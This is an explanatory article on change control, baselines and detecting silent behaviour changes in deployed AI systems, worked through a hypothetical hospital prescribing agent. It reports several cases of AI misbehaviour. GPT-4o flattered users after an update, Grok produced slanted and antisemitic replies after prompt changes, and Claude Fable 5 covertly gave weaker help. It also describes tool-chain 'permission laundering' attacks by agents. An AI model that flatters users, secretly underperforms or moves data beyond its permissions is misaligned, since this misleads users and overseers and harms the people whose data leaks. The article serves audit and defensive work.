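# Change control and audit trails for updates to high-assurance AI systems

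## High assurance, baselines and change control

Change control is the process by which an organisation describes, assesses, approves, tests, releases and records a proposed change to a system. Car makers, drug manufacturers and operators of large computer systems all use it. The organisation also keeps an audit trail, a time-ordered record of events and changes that lets another party later reconstruct and check what happened. Both matter most for high-assurance systems, which people may use only while documented evidence shows that they meet stated safety or security requirements. Flight-control software is the standard example. An AI system becomes high-assurance when someone relies on it for work where failure would have serious consequences and must document why that reliance is justified.

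Such evidence always concerns a particular version, because testers examined one build with one group of settings. After an alteration, the results may no longer hold, and someone has to find out whether they do. The organisation therefore keeps a baseline, which is a record of the exact set of components and settings that the approvers accepted. The configuration management guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) defines a baseline in nearly the same way, as specifications that reviewers formally agreed at a given point in time. Any component or setting that people may alter only through change control is a configuration item. Each approved change produces a new baseline, and the old one lapses but stays on file.

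### A hospital agent and its baseline

A hypothetical hospital installs an agent to help with prescribing. An agent is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps, choosing an action at each. The model's weights, often billions of numbers set by training, determine how it turns input text into output text. A provider, not the hospital, holds the weights and serves the model at an endpoint, a network address to which customers send requests. Hospital staff wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions in ordinary language that precede each request. The agent acts by calling tools, which are functions outside the model, such as a search of the patient record. Its memory consists of notes that it stores in one session and reads in later ones.

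The agent reads patient records and drafts medication orders, but cannot submit them. A pharmacist reads each draft and approves, edits or rejects it. The agent logs every draft and stores ward preferences, such as the surgical ward's practice of switching patients from a drip to tablets as soon as they can swallow.

The hospital uses hashes to identify files exactly. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that, in practice, no other file shares. A signer computes a digital signature from the file using a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder signed that exact file.

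| Configuration item | What the hospital approved | Who is able to alter it |
|---|---|---|
| Model | One dated version of the provider's model, by name | The provider |
| Sampling settings | How much randomness the model uses; maximum length of a draft | Hospital IT |
| System prompt | One text file, by hash | Hospital IT |
| Agent software | The code linking model, tools and records, with its libraries, by hash | Hospital IT and software suppliers |
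| Tools | Read a patient record; look up a drug; place a draft in the pharmacist's queue | Hospital IT |
| Permissions | Read-only access to records; no right to submit an order | Records administrators |
| Drug list | One edition of the hospital's list of drugs and dose limits | Pharmacy department |
| Memory | Ward preferences only, with the contents as of the day of approval | The agent, as it works |
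| Routing (which model or endpoint handles a request) | Everything to one endpoint, no fallback model | Hospital IT, and the provider behind the endpoint |
| Logging | Every draft, the data behind it, the versions in use, the pharmacist's decision | Hospital IT |
| Keys | One key that identifies the hospital to the provider; one that signs log entries | Hospital security team; the provider for the first |
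| Pharmacist's check | A pharmacist reads every draft before it becomes an order | Pharmacy department |

The last row belongs in the table even though it is not software, because NIST counts operational procedures as part of a baseline. If the hospital let a busy pharmacist approve drafts in batches, the system would change without any file changing. The first row identifies the model only by name, whereas the hospital holds a fingerprint of the prompt.

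### One change through the cycle

Suppose a ward sister complains that the agent drafts tablet prescriptions for patients who have trouble swallowing. She wants a new line in the system prompt telling the agent to prescribe the liquid form in its drafts when the record notes such trouble.

The usual reference for what happens next is NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), usually called SP 800-53. It catalogues safeguards, or "controls", each with a code. The controls that cover this cycle are CM-3 (change control), CM-4 (impact analysis) and CM-5 (restrictions on who can make changes). The catalogue leaves blanks for each organisation to fill in. For example, Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-3 Configuration Change Control* has the change board meet weekly and staff keep records of changes for at least 365 days.

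First, someone records the request and checks whether it needs change control. Under CM-3, the organisation decides beforehand which types of change do, and some may be exempt or approved in advance. The hospital has listed system prompt changes as needing change control, so the sister's line goes through the full process.

Next is the impact analysis, which CM-4 requires before the change is made. A pharmacist and an engineer review the proposed line for problems that the wording of the request doesn't reveal. Liquids come in strengths per millilitre, so drafts will now contain a volume as well as a weight of drug, and a conversion error could mean ten times the dose. Replacing a slow-release tablet with the ordinary liquid form may also require smaller doses at shorter intervals. The reviewers also need to check whether the pharmacist's screen shows the concentration.

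The hospital then tests the change in an environment separate from the live one. It runs the old and new prompts on stored cases, including many from patients who swallow normally and whose drafts should not change. In NIST's nine-step sequence, testing comes before approval so that the board can see the results before it decides.

Under separation of duties, whoever makes a change may not approve it. NIST recommends that at least one authorised person independent of the requester vet every change under control. For a high-impact system, the board may need at least three members. Vendors can attend and advise but not vote. CM-5 enforces these rules through limits on access, without which an engineer in a hurry could bypass approval and edit the live prompt. Its stricter form, dual authorisation, requires two qualified people to approve and implement any change to the chosen components.

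How much of this applies depends on how much harm a failure would do. CSF Tools' *CM-3* reference page gives the impact level for each optional part of the control. Testing before release is in the standard set for both moderate- and high-impact systems, while software that blocks a change until it has been approved is only in the high-impact set. Four parts are in neither set: software that rolls out approved changes, an automatic response to unauthorised changes, a periodic review to look for unauthorised changes, and a block on changes in circumstances the organisation names. A hospital that takes only the standard set for CM-3 could leave out all four.

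A hospital should release an update in stages, to one ward for a week and then to the rest. CM-3 does not mention stages. The discussion of SI-2, the control on fixing flaws, gives a "staggered deployment strategy" as an example of what organisations may consider, according to the text reproduced by Open Security Architecture. A hospital could therefore satisfy CM-3, CM-4 and CM-5 and still switch every ward over at once.

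After release, the hospital verifies that the change went in correctly, updates the baseline and closes the request. It keeps the previous baseline so that it can roll back the change. If pharmacists on the first ward reject more drafts than before, the hospital restores the old prompt. A large enough change may require the hospital to seek new approval for the whole system.

### Emergencies

Suppose the liquid rule has passed every test, but at two in the morning the agent drafts a tenfold dose of liquid morphine. The hospital can't wait for the weekly board. NIST allows the staff on duty to act under instructions the organisation has written in advance for unscheduled changes, and the board reviews what they did as soon as is practical. The impact analysis still takes place afterwards, using logs and interviews with whoever made the change. The best emergency change is usually to return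 to the previous baseline, for which the hospital already has evidence, or to switch to drafting by hand, because a new prompt improvised at night has no evidence behind it.

An emergency change is a known departure from the change control process, but other departures are discovered only when someone compares the running system with its baseline. NIST lists several causes of these, including staff who don't know the process exists and staff who believe it doesn't apply to them.

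Even planned updates involve a trade-off between speed and care. When NIST revised the catalogue in August 2025, it said that patching quickly gives attackers less time but raises the risk of disruption, while testing thoroughly lowers that risk but gives attackers more time. The revision added a control under which organisations look for the root cause when an update fails, and left CM-3, CM-4 and CM-5 unchanged.

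### The CrowdStrike outage

In July 2024 an update to configuration data from CrowdStrike, a US security company, crashed Windows computers at organisations that had done nothing to install it. The update was for Falcon, a product whose sensor runs deep inside the operating system of each customer's machine and watches for attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two routes for updates. New versions of the sensor, including its code and machine-learning models, went through automated and manual testing, then to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters, and then to all customers, who could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike delivered "Rapid Response Content", the patterns of behaviour for the sensor to match, more quickly from the cloud. An automatic checker, the Content Validator, examined each file, and CrowdStrike then released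 it to all customers at once, without letting them choose when to receive it.

The fault had been present since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) found that the definition of a new type of pattern had 21 input fields, but the sensor's code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm for months because every pattern of that type had a wildcard in the 21st field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never needed the missing value. The 12 automated test cases had the same wildcard, so they did not expose the mismatch either.

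At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more patterns, one of which required a specific value in field 21. The Content Validator passed that pattern because the validator was also written for 21 inputs. On customers' machines, the sensor read past the end of the list in memory when it looked for the missing value, which crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, but this did not restart the computers that had already crashed. On 29 July, ten days later, the company counted about 99 per cent of its Windows sensors online again. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* reports disruptions at 759 hospitals, detected by monitoring their internet addresses, which affected nearly 1,100 services. Of those services, 58.5 per cent were non-clinical or could not be classified, so the figure does not measure harm to patients.

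CrowdStrike correctly stressed in both documents that the content was configuration data and "not code or a kernel driver". But it used that classification to decide how much to check the file, which could crash a machine just as bad code could. Customers who had cautiously stayed a version behind still received the file if their sensor was version 7.11 or later. Microsoft's Windows certification tests did not prevent the crash either, because CrowdStrike puts each sensor release through them with whatever content files are current at the time, and they had never been run on the combination that crashed in July.

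The fast route let CrowdStrike respond to attackers without waiting for a change board. But the fault appeared at the first relevant event on each machine, so a trial on a small group of computers would probably have exposed it within minutes. CrowdStrike has since added such a trial, followed by release to progressively wider groups. It also now tests every new pattern, whereas before it relied on one test of each type. Customers can choose when and where content arrives.

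### Why an AI agent strains the cycle

The behaviour of the hospital's agent is determined mostly by its prompt text, routing settings and memory notes, which resemble CrowdStrike's content file more than its code. An organisation that decides how closely to review a change by whether it touches code will approve important changes without enough scrutiny.

NIST (2026) has begun to adapt its controls to AI. In a draft outline from January, it includes model configurations, data pipelines and machine-learning libraries in the baseline, and warns that minor configuration changes could significantly alter a model's behaviour. The outline covers predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will break down, and is written for moderate-impact systems. NIST also lists guidance for single agents and groups of agents in its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems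 COSIS* (2026), a project renamed after the president ordered agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence". As of October 2026, the predictive outline was still the only draft overlay on the project's page. The hospital therefore has to work out for itself much of how the controls apply to an agent that drafts medication orders.

Impact analysis is the first part of change control to become harder with an AI model. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a requirement to the code that fulfils it, and so judge what a change will affect. A model learns its behaviour from examples, and no part of its weights is labelled as the part that calculates doses. Reading the new line about liquids will not show whether it also affects drafts for patients who take tablets. The hospital can find out only by running the agent and checking its output, so it has to rely more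 on testing and less on analysis.

Testing is also harder, because a language model normally picks each next fragment of text partly at random, so the same patient record can yield different drafts on different runs. Suppose the new prompt produces a wrong dose for a certain patient once in a hundred runs. Twenty test runs would all miss the error about 82 per cent of the time, so a "pass" in the change record means little unless the record also gives the number of runs.

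The hospital's controls do not cover the provider's model. CM-5 lets the hospital restrict its own engineers, but not the provider's, who can alter the software behind the endpoint or retire the approved version. The hospital can then roll back only if the provider still offers the old model. CrowdStrike's customers were in a similar position, because their supplier's changes bypassed their own careful process.

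The agent also changes itself in use. NIST lists the ability to adapt as a characteristic of agent systems, which fits poorly with a method that starts from a fixed record of what the approvers accepted. When the agent notes a new ward preference, it changes a configuration item without a request, an analysis or a second person. Restoring last week's prompt does not remove notes the agent wrote under this week's prompt. The hospital could freeze the memory on the day of approval and lose most of its use, or approve rules for what the agent may write there and accept that the contents will come to differ from what the testers saw.

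## What a silent behaviour change is

A silent behaviour change is a change in what a system does that exceeds an agreed tolerance and that nobody reported to the people who approved the system or rely on it. For example, the hospital's agent might start drafting different orders although nobody at the hospital has changed anything. The provider may have changed something behind the endpoint without telling the hospital.

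A silent behaviour change can start in almost any part of an AI system. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) sorts changes to deployed systems by layer. The model layer is the weights. The system layer includes prompts, safety filters, tools, routing and the amount of computing the model may use for an answer. The surface layer covers differences between a provider's chatbot and the service it sells to programmers. Abraham and Bucknall observe that current rules deal mainly with the model layer, while many changes happen in the system layer.

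### How far behaviour may move

To set a tolerance, the hospital picks a kind of case, a way to score the drafts and a margin. If *p* was the error rate on those cases at approval, *q* is the rate now and *δ* is the margin, behaviour has moved beyond tolerance when |*q* − *p*| > *δ*. A hospital that cares only about deterioration would use *q* − *p* > *δ* instead. It might allow a rise of five percentage points in the share of drafts that need rewording, but no rise in tenfold dose errors.

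The customer has to choose these margins, because the provider doesn't know which failures matter to each customer. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant whose database code must pass more than 95 per cent of its tests, whose structured output must always follow the required format, and whose code must contain no security violations. The paper scores each category separately, since a single overall score can rise while one category fails.

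### Who has to hear about it

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, let customers request a model by the name "deepseek-chat" and repeatedly changed which model that name referred to. Abraham and Bucknall counted ten releases in nineteen months, all listed in DeepSeek's public release notes. A customer who read the notes knew about the changes, unlike a pharmacist using a product built on that name. Some providers let customers avoid such changes by requesting a fixed version. In their scoring, Abraham and Bucknall treat a change as disclosed only if the notice ties it to a named version and a date. For a high-assurance system, the notice must also reach the people who approved the system.

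People affected by a change may learn little from a published notice, as a dispute in June 2026 showed. Anthropic, a US developer, had released a model called Claude Fable 5 with a 319-page system card, a document about its safety testing. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that, according to a paragraph in the card, the model would deliberately give weaker help with building advanced AI models without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, the launch announcement omitted this restriction and listed only three others, all of which came with a visible notice.

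Fable 5 was new, so it had no baseline to depart from, but someone who had approved it after reading the announcement would have been wrong about what it did. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* gives a reason for the secrecy: people trying to get round a filter learn from each visible refusal. But secrecy also prevents users from reporting requests that the filter flags by mistake. Anthropic apologised the day after release and made the restriction visible. One commenter on the post was later notified of a switch to an older model while checking the mathematics in a research paper, and said the work was good enough that the switch would have gone unnoticed without the notice.

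### What falls outside the definition

A provider can make an unannounced change without any effect that matters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports 37 suspected changes across 29 endpoints, found by looking for small shifts in the probabilities models assign to the next fragment of text. A shift that small may never alter a dose. Even if the behaviour the hospital approved is intact, the hospital would still want to know, because a configuration item was changed without going through change control.

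An announced change can also have an effect that nobody foresaw. If the hospital's new line about liquid medicines changed doses for patients on tablets, the impact analysis and the tests would have missed the effect, but the staff would know which change to suspect and which prompt to restore.

Ordinary variation between runs is harder to rule out. Customers can set a model's temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so that it always picks the most likely fragment of text. The output can still vary, because the hardware may round numbers differently depending on how many requests it handles together, and a tiny difference can change which fragment is picked when two are almost equally likely. *PromptResponse* (2026) cites a study by Atil and colleagues of five models on eight tasks, in which accuracy at supposedly deterministic settings varied by up to 15 per cent between runs. *Beyond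 Reproducibility* (2026) compared the underlying probabilities on several kinds of chip. Probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 varied substantially, while those near 0 or 1 barely changed, so a model's output is least repeatable when the next fragment is least certain.

A database function that Anthropic's Sonnet 4 wrote for Chishti and colleagues passed every test one day and failed one the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change to the provider's infrastructure, but they had run each prompt only three to five times, by hand, so ordinary variation explains the result just as well. The hospital needs to record the spread of results at approval, as well as the average, so that it has a baseline for judging later poor results.

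Finally, the inputs may shift while the system stays the same. If the hospital opens a children's ward, where doses depend on body weight, the agent may make more mistakes even though nothing in the baseline has changed. The hospital can check whether the patients or the system changed by rerunning its stored cases. If the results differ from those at approval by more than the usual spread, the system has changed; otherwise, the patients have.

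### Settings and software around the model

In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed weeks of complaints about Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to three separate changes. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) confirms that none of them altered the model's weights.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which governs how long the model thinks before it answers, from high to medium. At the high setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, the medium setting gave slightly worse results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the decision in a message inside the product, so the change was not silent. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic added notices showing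 how to raise the setting, but most people left it at medium. On 7 April the company restored the old default, and by its own account the change had been a poor choice.

The change made to Claude Code on 26 March was a silent behaviour change. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning so that the model can see why it took each step. To make it cheaper to resume a session left idle for over an hour, engineers wrote code to delete the old reasoning once. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning. It repeated itself and chose odd tools. The code had passed human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test and a period of use by staff. After users complained, Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause, and released a fix on 10 April.

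Anthropic called the idle session a "corner case". Willison (2026) reported having 11 such sessions open at the time and estimated that he spent more time in them than in new ones. Customers have another reason to set their own tolerance, since a fault that is rare across all users can affect one of them constantly.

On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no loss of quality. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each and used a wider set of tests. One test showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April. The change was unannounced, so whether it was a silent behaviour change depends on the customer's margin. The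 drop was within tolerance for a customer who could accept 5 per cent on that test, but not for one who could accept only 1 per cent.

### Prompt changes that nobody approved

Grok is a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X. In February 2025 an employee added an instruction to Grok's system prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). eWeek reported that code reviewers missed the change. Users spotted it because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company then removed the instruction.

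At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed Grok's prompt again. Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a conspiracy theory, in replies to unrelated questions, including one about a photograph of a dog. xAI's statement, reproduced in Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI Says 'Unauthorized Modification' Made Grok Spout White Genocide Conspiracy*, gives the time of the change but does not name who made it. The company admitted that someone had bypassed its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Aric Toler, a New York Times reporter, documented the behaviour the same day. People noticed it quickly because the replies were absurd. An instruction that slanted only the answers about South Africa could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

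Publishing a prompt lets people see changes to the prompt, but not changes to the rest of the system. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suggests that xAI may have adjusted the model by other means, such as retraining. But Grok also draws on posts and other sources that change every day, and a change in those could have had the same result.

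In July 2025, a code update accidentally brought old instructions back into Grok's prompt, including one telling it not to fear offending people who are "politically correct". Grok then posted antisemitic replies for 16 hours. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI found the lines responsible by removing parts of the instructions and watching what changed. Someone reviewing only edits to the prompt would have missed the change because it came from a code update.

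### The machines that serve the model

A provider can change what customers receive without changing the model's weights or prompt. Anthropic, which runs its Claude models on three kinds of chip, introduced three faults into the surrounding software in August 2025. It described them the next month in *A postmortem of three recent issues*.

From 5 August some requests to Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs and got worse answers. At first this affected 0.8 per cent of requests. On 29 August engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent more requests to the long-input servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the problem affected 16 per cent of requests. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of bad answers while others had none. Anthropic released a fix on 4 September. The company does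 not say whether the long-input servers held the same weights.

On 25 August engineers misconfigured servers that use Google's TPU chips. The model occasionally gave a high probability to fragments that made no sense in context, so an English answer might contain Thai characters, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

The remaining fault appeared when engineers tried to fix an older one. Some steps in the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which fragment was most likely, and the most likely one was sometimes dropped from the options. Engineers had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August they rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. It had been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code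 into instructions for the chip. This bug sometimes made a fast, approximate search for the most likely fragments return completely wrong results. Whether it appeared depended on the number of requests processed together, and even on whether debugging tools were running. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5, suspected it on Opus 3 and never reproduced it on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change on all three.

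Anthropic normally checks such releases with benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then tries them on a small group. Users began to complain in early August, but the company did not open its investigation until late in the month. It could not have warned anyone earlier because it did not know about the change. A change can therefore be silent without the provider concealing it, and the hospital gets no warning in either case.

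### New weights under an old name

OpenAI changed the weights of GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, in an update on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces this to training in which the model learns to produce responses that score well on a set of reward signals. Engineers had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial alone. Together, these changes probably weakened the main signal, which had held sycophancy in check.

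The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy test to weigh against the good results, and it launched the update. By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. Staff changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday they began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

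OpenAI expected the change to be subtle, so it did not proactively announce it, and it later conceded that it had put too little information in its release notes. A user could have known about the update without knowing that it affected how readily the model agreed, which is very close to not being told for someone relying on the model's judgement.

| Change | Configuration item | Weights retrained? | First sign of trouble | Time live | Silent? |
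|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, lower effort | Default setting | No | Users | 34 days | No |
| Claude Code, deleted reasoning | Agent software | No | Users | 15 days | Yes |
| Claude Code, length limit | System prompt | No | Anthropic's wider tests | 4 days | Depends on the margin |
| Grok, February 2025 | System prompt | No | Users reading the prompt | Start not published | Yes |
| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | No | Users and a reporter | Under 2 days | Yes |
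| Claude, wrong servers | Routing | Not stated | Users | 30 days to first fix | Yes |
| Claude, stray characters | Server settings | No | Anthropic's investigation | 8 days | Yes |
| Claude, compiler bug | Server software | No | Anthropic on Haiku 3.5, users on Opus 3 | About 10 to 18 days | Yes |
| GPT-4o | Model | Yes | User feedback and internal signals | About 5 days | Largely |

### Why detection was slow

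Anthropic's engineers twice faced several faults at once. Each fault affected different users at different times, so the complaints contradicted one another and seemed random. When complaints jumped on 29 August 2025, nobody connected them with that day's routine traffic change. A dated record of changes helps in such cases only if someone compares it with the complaints.

The tests were also too noisy to show a small loss. If a model passes 80 per cent of the tasks in a 100-task benchmark, chance alone gives the score a standard error of four percentage points, more than the drop that Anthropic eventually tied to the length limit. The test machines add more noise. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a six-point gap on one coding benchmark between the setups with the most and the least computing resources. In 2025, Anthropic's evaluations missed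 the damage partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and can still complete the task.

Anthropic's privacy rules limit when its staff may read users' conversations, especially those that nobody has submitted as feedback, so engineers often could not see the best evidence, the answers people were complaining about. A provider would also have trouble seeing the hospital's failed drafts, because they contain patient records that the hospital can't simply forward.

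In the Claude Code case, many of Anthropic's staff used a build meant for testing new features instead of the one customers had. Two unrelated experiments also made the deleted-reasoning bug hard to reproduce. One of them changed how reasoning appeared on screen, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tried the public build. The hospital would repeat this mistake if its pharmacists tested the agent through a separate account with different settings.

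Some users had better records than the developer's tests provided. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from researching first towards editing first. Anthropic's account does not confirm everything in her analysis, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found. The hospital could analyse its log of pharmacists' edits in a similar way, if it knows what a normal week looks like.

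### When the average improves

Suppose the provider swaps in a better model without announcing it. On the hospital's 1,000 stored cases, the old model drafted 950 orders correctly and the new one drafts 970. To produce that net gain of 20, the new model could have fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed 45 and broken 25.

Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips across five updates to small models with public weights. On a set of programming problems, each new version failed 10 to 17 of the problems that the old one had solved, which was at least 8 per cent of them. The study took one answer per model, so some flips may be near-ties that came out differently. *MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative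 flips where the average gain was smaller. This is a problem because a provider is least likely to announce an update that it considers minor.

Predicting which answers an update will break is also hard. Sheng and Lu tried signals such as the new model's confidence and the distance between the two versions' probabilities, and none worked best for every task or every update. Many require access to a model's internal workings, which the hospital doesn't have.

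An undisclosed update that improves drafts on average is still a silent behaviour change if it exceeds the hospital's limit for any one category of error. There is a fair case for exempting such updates, because patients would get better drafts and a notice for every adjustment might bury the few that matter. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* reports that Nebius AI, a company that hosts models, said it makes changes regularly. But if the 25 broken cases include one new tenfold dose, the update has exceeded the limit for that category, however many other drafts improved. Pharmacists will also be looking for errors in the wrong places, because they have learned where the old model tends to err.

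If every category stays within its margin, the swap is unannounced but isn't a silent behaviour change. The provider can't establish whether this is the case because it doesn't know the hospital's margins, and the hospital won't think to test unless it hears about the swap. The change itself therefore has to trigger the duty to give notice, before anyone has judged its effect. Abraham and Bucknall propose a graded version in which providers would log every change to components such as prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period, update their documentation when measured behaviour drifts past a threshold, and repeat the full evaluation after a large shift in capability or refusals. They offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and leave open which behaviours should count and how much drift is too much.

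## Changes to permissions and keys

The hospital can check a change to the agent's permissions against every possible request, whereas it can test a new prompt only on a sample of cases. A permission policy is a set of exact rules that allows or refuses each request, with no randomness. A request consists of a principal (who is asking), an action, a resource (the thing acted on) and sometimes details such as an amount or a time.

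### The no-new-access test

A new policy grants no new access if the old policy allows every request that the new one allows. Let *old*(*r*) and *new*(*r*) mean that the old and new policies, respectively, allow request *r*. The change fails this test if *new*(*r*) ∧ ¬*old*(*r*) is true for some *r*, where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, offers this test in its IAM Access Analyzer product. The product's engine, Zelkova, translates policies into logical formulas and passes them to a program called an SMT solver. According to AWS, such a solver either proves that a formula holds for all values of its variables or returns values that make it false. Given *x* + *y* > *x* − *y*, it might return *x* = 5, *y* = −1. Because the solver uses algebra and logic instead of trying requests one by one, it can cover an unlimited number of file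 names or amounts.

Suppose an upgrade to the hospital's record system stops the agent from filing drafts. An engineer gets it working again by replacing the permission "draft order" with "all order actions", a group that also contains "submit order" and "cancel order". As formulas, the two policies are:

- *old*(*r*): principal = agent ∧ action = draft order
- *new*(*r*): principal = agent ∧ action ∈ {draft order, submit order, cancel order}

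The solver searches for a request that satisfies the second formula but not the first. Such a request must come from the agent and use an action in the group other than "draft order". The solver returns a counterexample in which the agent uses "submit order" on some patient's order. The engineer can now see that the agent could place orders that no pharmacist has read. "Cancel order" would have been an equally valid answer, but the solver returns only one, so the engineer has to run the check again after ruling out submission.

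Access Analyzer would not give the engineer this example. It returns PASS or FAIL and identifies the policy statements responsible, and a FAIL means only that the new policy "might allow new access" (AWS, *CheckNoNewAccess*). *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes Zelkova's translation as sound but not complete, so a PASS is reliable but a FAIL can be a false alarm.

AWS designed Cedar, a newer open-source policy language, to allow exact answers and concrete counterexamples. Torlak used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that the Cedar analysis neither misses new access nor reports it falsely, provided the solver is correct. On eight example applications, the median query took less than 20 milliseconds to prepare and less than 40 to solve.

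People easily misread policies, so the check is worth running even on small edits. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a rule that allows bulk discounts except on limited-edition products. Someone then limits that exception to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule allows the discount on an order for 73 limited-edition items, which the old rule refused, even though the new rule is longer and looks stricter. Cedar's comparison tool labels this change "More permissive". AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* lists the other possible labels as equivalent, less permissive and incomparable (each policy allows something the other refuses). A change passes the no-new-access test only if it is equivalent or less permissive.

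AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* shows how to run the test automatically on every proposed edit before release. Its example compares the new policy with a fixed reference policy instead of the previous version. The hospital should make both comparisons. If it compares each policy only with the previous version, an exception that someone once approved becomes part of the next baseline, and later comparisons won't show it. Comparing each policy with a reference that denies "submit order" would flag the exception every time.

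A policy that passes can still change what the agent does. If the hospital withdraws the agent's access to kidney test results, the new policy passes because it allows less than the old one. But the agent may then draft full doses for patients whose kidneys can't clear the drug, so the hospital has to rerun its stored cases even when it removes a permission.

The test also assumes that something outside the model enforces the policy. AgentCore, AWS's platform for running agents, has a gateway between the agent and its tools that allows a call only if a Cedar policy permits it. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) dates the feature's general release to 3 March. The gateway can reject a draft above a set dose, but the model writes the dose and the other inputs, so the gateway can't check whether the model copied the patient's weight correctly.

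Finally, a check on a single policy can miss access that depends on two. *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine* (Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user in one account who wants to read files in another. The files' policy trusts the user's account as a whole, and the user's own policy permits reading those files. The user gets access only because both policies are in place. The hospital therefore has to test the agent's policy together with the record system's own rules.

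### Permissions that are dangerous together

The test checks one request at a time, so it can't detect a harmful sequence. Suppose the pharmacy switches the agent from looking up drugs in a local copy of a reference book to searching an outside website. The solver flags the new permission, and a reviewer approves it because searching for a drug is harmless. But the agent can also read patient records, so it could now put a patient's name and diagnosis into a search, and the policy would allow every step.

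*ChainCaps* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this "permission laundering". In its example, an agent reads a salary spreadsheet, summarises it alongside public figures and emails the summary to a distribution list. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026) scanned 10,121 servers that provide tools to agents and found that chains of tools were a recurring source of risk. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 89 sources and named limiting combined permissions as one of the two main unsolved problems.

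ChainCaps gives every piece of data a budget, which is the set of places it may still go. When a tool *t* turns inputs *x*₁ to *x*ₖ into an output *y*, the budget of the output is

*B*(*y*) = *Pass*(*t*) ∩ *B*(*x*₁) ∩ … ∩ *B*(*x*ₖ)

where *Pass*(*t*) is a limit that the operator sets for that tool, and ∩ keeps only the places that appear in every set. A summary of salaries and public news can therefore go only where the salaries could go. Jiang and colleagues tested five models on 56 attack tasks and 26 ordinary ones. Attacks succeeded 25 to 68 per cent of the time without the defence and 0 to 4.8 per cent with it, and the agents still completed at least 96 per cent of the ordinary tasks. The defence depends on accurate descriptions of each tool and data source. In a separate comparison, it blocked every attack with descriptions written by experts, but only 27.3 per cent with naive ones.

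This rule would block a legitimate search at the hospital, because the name of the drug to look up comes from the patient's record and so inherits the record's budget. ChainCaps allows exceptions through signed tokens, each valid for one request, but issuing one for every lookup would be tedious. Keeping the drug reference inside the hospital is simpler.

### Tools that change after approval

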